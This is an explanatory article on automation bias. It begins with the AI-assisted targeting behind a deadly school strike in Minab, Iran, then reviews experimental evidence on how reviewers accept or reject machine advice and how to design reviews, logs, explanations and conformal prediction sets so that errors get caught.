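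The school had once stood inside a Guard compound. A wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A Reuters investigation found that the school also had an entry in a local business directory and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils (*Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence*, TimesLIVE, 2026).

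At least one American analyst noticed the changes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst wrote a remark about them in 2019, in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The database, which dates from the 1980s, often relies on people typing in changes, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

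By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike, according to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used outdated data to create the target coordinates, according to Middle East Eye, which cited the same newspaper. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The report was still unreleased in early December, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

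Those officials told Bloomberg, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that the misclassified school was entered into Maven along with other potential targets. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

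It is not publicly known whether an algorithm or a person put the school on the list of recommendations, what the approving officers saw, or whether they would have struck the school without Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Central Command's commander has said that people kept final authority over targets.

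In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This error is separate from the outdated classification, although both could have contributed. If the officers had both pieces of information, it would matter a great deal whether the report about the commander was independent evidence or relied on the old classification. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact. The US State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

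The database error predated the campaign and could have misled officers working entirely by hand. People had several opportunities to catch it, but the organisation had removed some of those opportunities. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. US doctrine also makes target vetting optional, although officials would examine new images and disagreements about what a target is during vetting. According to the best-supported account, Maven passed on a human error quickly, and some of its users wrongly assumed it would check for such errors.

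Adding inputs to Maven would have solved the problem only if they had included the 2019 remark or other evidence of the school. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and analysts receive more information from public sources. But The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises further Bloomberg reporting, notes that Maven still cannot correct the official database. An error it catches on one list could return on the next. A safer rule would let anyone who finds contradictory evidence suspend the database entry until a named person resolves the conflict.

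### Does a structured method help?

Intelligence agencies already teach a method for weighing conflicting evidence called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The last step is to check which items the conclusion depends on most and whether they could be wrong.

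In the Minab case, the two explanations would be "Guard facility" and "school". The building's position beside a base fits both, so it does little to distinguish them. The play markings fit a school much better. The table makes this difference easier to see than a list of reasons to believe that the site is military would.

But experiments give the method little support. In a 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not, and reported in 2019 that the trained analysts skipped some steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and ACH may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith's experiment, also published in 2019, found no significant reduction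 in confirmation bias.

In a 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts trained in ACH with analysts who were not. Those using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but the others estimated probabilities slightly more accurately. The 2018 and 2019 papers share two authors and appear to draw on the same group of analysts, so they should not count as independent results. All of these experiments were small and used artificial problems. They cannot rule out that ACH helps in long investigations where analysts might otherwise forget an explanation.

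One likely reason for the poor results is that ACH does not require analysts to combine evidence correctly. Marking an item "consistent" or "inconsistent" loses most of the information in a likelihood ratio, since an item twice as likely under one explanation as under another can get the same mark as one 50 times as likely. The table also makes double counting easy, because three reports copied from one database fill three rows. Analysts who use ACH should group the rows by origin and estimate how strongly each group favours one explanation over another.

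Mandel and his colleagues found that simple statistics were a more effective remedy. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then combined the estimates of several analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%. But combining estimates cannot correct an error in evidence that all the analysts share, so a team given only the outdated entry for Minab would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

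## Recognise when people accept wrong machine output

In the experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians who could diagnose most patients unaided still followed an AI that was wrong. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses something the machine did not flag. A bank analyst makes the first kind of error by closing a suspicious case because the software scored it as low-risk, and the second by reading through an account and overlooking a strange payment because no alert appeared beside it.

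Commission errors are easier to find afterwards than omission errors, because the log records both the recommendation and that someone accepted it, while an omission error usually leaves no entry.

### The original experiment

Psychologists first measured both errors in a simulated flight task, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) and in more detail in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that monitored the system, announced events and told them what to do, and the other half worked without one. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka had told the students who used it that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

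| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Followed, of the six wrong instructions | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused new errors but still improved the total score. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the other 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the unannounced events are.

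The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they reported this feeling after the task and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

### Why people miss the errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong machine output. People may save effort by not checking, or they may anchor on the machine's answer, keeping their own judgement close to the first answer they see. If the machine has a good record, they may trust it too much. Other tasks may also take up their attention.

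If people accept wrong output to save effort, they should do better when the evidence is already in front of them. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students knew how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the flight task followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, rather than because they had checked them and trusted the computer more.

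Checking can fail too. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The software recorded which readings each student opened. In one experiment, 11 of 88 students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
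- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the flow was much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues attribute the four cases to inattention, which they call looking without seeing. Anchoring could also contribute, since a student who expected a normal reading might later remember one. But anchoring cannot explain everything, because many analysts in Anthropic's trial stated a preference and then abandoned it after the agent argued against it.

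Among students who had never seen the diagnostic aid fail, 20% accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had seen it fail once. The number of correct diagnoses students had seen beforehand made no clear difference. Among those who had seen no failures, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The groups were small, but the results suggest that seeing one failure matters more than the number of earlier successes.

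The clearest evidence on divided attention comes from a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. People missed many failures of an automated monitor when they had other tasks, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. Skitka and Manzey both gave their participants several tasks at once, so their error rates may not apply to someone who reviews one case at a time.

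### Experience and knowledge of AI

Wrong advice misleads radiologists even though they read one case at a time. Sánchez describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
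|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions. They do not show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

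*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, the unchanged result among the most experienced could be due to chance.

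People can interpret data correctly and still follow a wrong machine estimate when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who received wrong AI estimates changed the patient's care to match the estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the breast image correctly. A test that scores only the classification would miss these errors.

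Knowing about AI may affect reliance on it differently from knowing the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an initial answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know only a little about AI.

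The data do not establish that interpretation. The rates include changes made after good advice, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more bias. The researchers also could not assign AI knowledge at random, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets' military and AI training may have helped, but they were also much better at the task, with 77% of the practice images right. The public got 52% right, barely better than guessing. People who know they are guessing have good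 reason to take advice, so skill may explain part of the gap even though the statistical model included practice scores.

### When results contradict the machine

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers notice a bad system once they see results, using two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

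| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, and without it | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness as judged for each group (0–100) | 70 and 51 | 68 and 47 |
| True effectiveness for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the physicians saw a drug make no difference and still rated it as fairly effective. Following the labels also gave them less evidence that the labels were wrong. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few recoveries without the drug to compare with recoveries with it. One physician's results would be noisy, but most of that noise should cancel out across 118 physicians.

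Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had told the physicians whether the system was reliable. These reasons explain the decisions to treat better than they explain the final ratings. In an earlier study by the same group, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI, so the cause may be trust in labels generally.

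### Is it automation, or any wrong advice?

The same doubt applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points.

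Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source might have produced the same result. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter, for example, might mislead a physician just as easily. The trial cannot rule this out, because all the advice came from ChatGPT.

Researchers could give physicians identical advice, right or wrong, and randomly label it as coming from an AI or a human colleague. If wrong advice did more harm under the AI label, the extra harm would be due to physicians believing it came from a machine. Another group should get no advice. If that group scored 75%, for example, most of the gap in Qazi's trial would be due to good advice helping the control group, and bad advice would have done little harm.

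Similar experiments in other settings support the objection. In *Do as AI say*, physicians assessed chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. According to the researchers' summary, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, wrong advice misled physicians whatever its labelled source, and those with less expertise in reading X-rays relied on it more. Each physician saw only eight cases. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5%) as after human advice (6.1%).

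In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less when they thought AI had suggested it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were correct. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too generous. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

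Teachers left much of the harsh grading error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. The AI label accounts for less than a fifth of the total gap. Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to the AI's perceived ability, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

These studies suggest that wrong advice is dangerous from any source and that an AI label sometimes makes it worse. Label experiments also leave out some features of real software, such as giving advice on every case in the same assured style. Whether the harm comes from the advice or the label matters to designers mainly when they choose a remedy, because if any early advice can mislead a reviewer, replacing the machine's suggestion with a colleague's will not solve the problem.

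There is less evidence from practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that physicians with and without a chatbot's help wrote almost indistinguishable notes. This suggests that those with help were not copying the chatbot's text, but the trial did not test what they would do if the chatbot was wrong.

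### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of which were wrong. They were then less willing to rely on the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

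The students in Manzey's experiment reacted similarly. One failure sharply reduced their trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. However, as their trust fell, they also checked the machine's diagnoses better, and they continued to do so after their trust recovered. Dietvorst's participants could not verify the model's answers and had to choose whose forecasts to use. Distrust is therefore useful if it makes people check the machine's answers, but harmful if they ignore the machine instead.

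Experts may be especially prone to ignoring good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust them. Confidence can lead experts to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones. However, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no general preference for human answers when people evaluated responses to economic questions.

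### How to read the override log

Managers often judge reviewers by how frequently they override the machine. Suppose four teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no cases and override 100 machine answers:

| Team | Machine errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 | Sound reliance |
| B | 300 | 95 | 5 | 210 | Over-trust |
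| C | 10 | 9 | 91 | 92 | Under-trust |
| D | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 | Overrides unrelated to errors |

All four teams have an override rate of 10%, so this rate doesn't distinguish them. Checking only whether the overrides were right would also be misleading. Team B's overrides were right 95% of the time, the best result of the four, but the team accepted 205 machine errors. To detect such errors, a manager needs the true answers for a sample of the cases that reviewers accepted.

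The log should also record each reviewer's own answer before they see the machine's. In the earlier agreement table, the person working alone made the same error as the machine in 60 of the 120 cases the machine got wrong. A log without that first answer would count all 60 as wrong output that the person accepted, although the machine had no influence on them.

The West Point study may overcount the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44% of trials. Their analysis includes 516 trials, close to the expected total for all easier images shown with AI advice (236 cadets with five images each, and advice in four of nine conditions, gives about 524). Because the advice was right at random half the time, it would have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of these trials. The 44% therefore seems to include many cadets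 whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

With first answers, final answers and the truth, some patterns become informative:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers often change right answers to match the machine's wrong ones | Over-trust | Doubts they would have had anyway |
| Reviewers often keep wrong answers when the machine is right | Under-trust | No evidence to show which answer is right |
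| Overrides are most common where the machine makes most errors | Sound reliance | A rule that requires overrides in those cases |
| Overrides jump after one conspicuous error, and most of the new ones are wrong | Under-trust | A change in the mix of cases |
| Reviewers spend no longer on evidence that conflicts with the machine | Looking without seeing | Conflicts that are obvious at a glance |

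The last pattern comes from Manzey's first experiment. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on the conflicting readings, while those who accepted it did not.

A single accepted error is weak evidence that a reviewer trusts the machine too much. If the machine is right in 95% of its disagreements with the reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell which 5% it gets wrong, accepting its answer every time gives the best results. It is reasonable to conclude that the reviewer was too trusting only if they had evidence that could have revealed the error and time to use it.

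## Arrange the review so that people catch errors

A designer can change when reviewers see the machine's answer, what they see with it, and who else reads the case. Each choice affects two rates from the agreement table: r, the share of wrong machine answers that people reject, and k, the share of right ones that they keep. A design that makes people more suspicious of all machine answers raises r but lowers k.

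### Judge first, or see the machine's answer first

If people anchor on the machine's answer, making them commit to their own answer first should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other kinds of "cognitive forcing", their term for ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

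In one forcing design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
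| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall, forcing made almost no difference. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. This five-point loss nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

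The 27% figure combines all three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than the other two. People also tended to do best on the AI's errors when using the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chose its software by user preference might well pick the wrong design.

A trial with physicians gave a less favourable result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate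 in validation, then lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

As the AI became less accurate, the physicians did too, falling from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right and the AI-first group 65%, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

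The trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The two groups did not differ significantly over the whole session (p = 0.72). The pattern across blocks did differ (p = 0.037), but the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about seven points, calculated from the standard deviations, so that gap alone could be due to chance. In the same block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused the physicians. A yes-or-no system that is always wrong is also an odd test, because anyone who noticed could get every case right by giving the opposite answer.

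The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers did not fall significantly from block to block, but the physicians' confidence in those answers did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system. Judging first gave them an independent opinion, but after a disagreement they could only replay the same recording, which gave them no new reason to keep that opinion. In the meal experiment, by contrast, a person could look at the plate again and see an ingredient that the AI had missed.

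When the machine is good, seeing its answer early may even help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Clinician's opinion first, then the AI's | 82% | 688 seconds |
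| Clinician with ordinary reference sources | 75% | – |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Judging first took about a minute longer, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so any design that made clinicians accept more of its advice would have looked good. Even so, when clinicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

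*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research with a similar result, in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Early advice can raise a possibility that nobody had considered, but reviewers can just as easily adopt a wrong suggestion. Having reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer therefore suits tasks that they do well alone and where they can go back to evidence that would settle a disagreement. It also records their initial answers, which managers need to interpret an override log. If the machine is much better than the reviewers and they have no way to check it, they are unlikely to catch its errors in either order.

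A hospital can also combine the two approaches by asking for the clinician's answer and confidence first, then showing the AI's answer only where it is likely to help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the CheXpert study, who reported that the AI cut errors by ten percentage points in cases where the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. That figure covers only those cases, so a hospital would still need to test the rule on all its cases before relying on it.

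### Explanations that make checking easier

Designers often hope that people will catch a machine's mistakes if they can see its reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this by having people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from the US law school admission test. The study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each would have a chance to correct the other. Each condition had about 100 participants.

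Showing people the AI's answer and confidence was enough for them to outperform both the AI and people working alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, scored 88%. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the answer and confidence alone, even when a researcher wrote the explanations instead of the software.

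The averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

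In another test, people saw the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. They then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who suspects an answer is wrong still has to find the right one, and the AI was highly confident in some of its wrong answers, so people saw no counter-argument to those.

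Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking substantially easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

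| Design | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route, large maze | Lower |
| Route in words ("left, up, right"), medium or large maze | No better than the answer alone |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after it crosses a wall, large maze | Nobody accepted a wrong answer |

Small mazes were easy to solve without help, so the route saved little effort. Following written directions through a maze takes about as much work as solving it. The last result comes from only 15 people, but it shows how much can depend on the display. The route contained the same error in each version, and colour made the error obvious. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

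Unlike most real explanations, these contained a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, and in the experiment on respiratory failure, coloured maps of the X-ray did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased AI. A reader can test an answer by following the maze route, but a highlighted word or region only indicates what influenced the software.

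In the earlier formula p × d × L > c, a useful explanation raises d, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, or lowers c, the cost of a check. A bank alert that reads "unusual cash behaviour, risk 87%" does neither. One that reads "six cash deposits between $9,100 and $9,800 in eight days", with a link to each deposit, takes seconds to check and would expose a mistake such as counting one deposit twice. A designer can test an explanation by giving reviewers a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without it, and recording how long they take and which answers they accept. If the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it isn't helping reviewers tell them apart.

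### Confidence figures and sets of answers

A calibrated confidence figure tells reviewers which answers deserve more attention, but it does not tell them what else the answer might be. Conformal prediction addresses this by returning a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

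1. Take n past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

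With 199 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 180th score. Suppose it is 0.85. The set then includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%:

| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Chronic lung disease | Set shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 6% | 3% | Pneumonia |
| B | 62% | 28% | 10% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 40% | 35% | 25% | All three |

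The set is larger when the model is less sure. The method works with any model, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from the model's performance on past cases. It requires only that new cases be similar enough to past ones that shuffling their order would make no difference. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this condition.

The 90% is also an average. If the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the 8,000 easy cases and 70% of the 2,000 hard ones, the overall rate is 90%, but the doctor has much less protection on the hard cases, where it matters most. Sets can also contain answers that an expert would dismiss at once. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of cell samples, compared sets with several experts' answers and found that the sets reliably covered the true class but often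 added unlikely ones.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with conformal sets. They randomly assigned 450 members of the public to one of three tasks: recognising objects shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The three-answer lists and the conformal sets contained the true answer about equally often.

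People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59% with conformal sets and 55% with three answers, but the model alone scored 67%. The model alone was also more accurate than people with conformal sets on the names task. The benefit of conformal sets came mainly from cases where the set held a single answer. The sets did not consistently save time, since reading a list takes effort even when it narrows the choice.

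Long lists are harder to use. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an experiment with about 600 people. Overall, they labelled 41% of images correctly without help, 63% with the model's top answer and 66% with a conformal set. On ordinary images, accuracy fell as the sets grew, and in 60% of the wrong answers that people gave with conformal sets, the right label was in the set and they missed it. The results for difficult images that the researchers had distorted were more varied:

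| Average size of the conformal set | No help | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, the set nearly doubled people's accuracy, while a single confident answer reduced it. In the second, people with a set of about 90 labels did no better than people with nothing, and people with shorter lists did worse than people with nothing. A designer can therefore cap the size of the sets. When a set exceeds the cap, the software should show a message that it cannot narrow the choice and leave the reviewer to judge alone or ask a specialist.

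A set also leaves out the probabilities of its answers, which a decision may need. Patient B's set would look the same if the probabilities were 80% and 16%, but a doctor might treat those two situations differently. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not fully defined, because an ideal decision weighs both the probability and the consequences of each possibility. Showing a calibrated probability beside each answer in the set would provide some of the missing information.

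Reviewers may not accept a computer's answer even when it is confident and correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI assigned a high probability of severe stenosis to all the severe cases. With its help, the cardiologists read faster and more consistently, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and these errors persisted after the AI had indicated the right diagnosis.

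### Warnings about particular answers

A general reminder that software makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewer find them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had tested physicians with planted errors in 2025, tried a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without a "nudge", a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choice. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

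The nudge first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. It then showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green, though still with a caution, if it was 100%.

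Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The scoring gave most weight to the final diagnosis, so the difference is likely to matter clinically, but the interval runs from a very small benefit to a large one. The figure averages all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice more often and how much from trusting good advice more.

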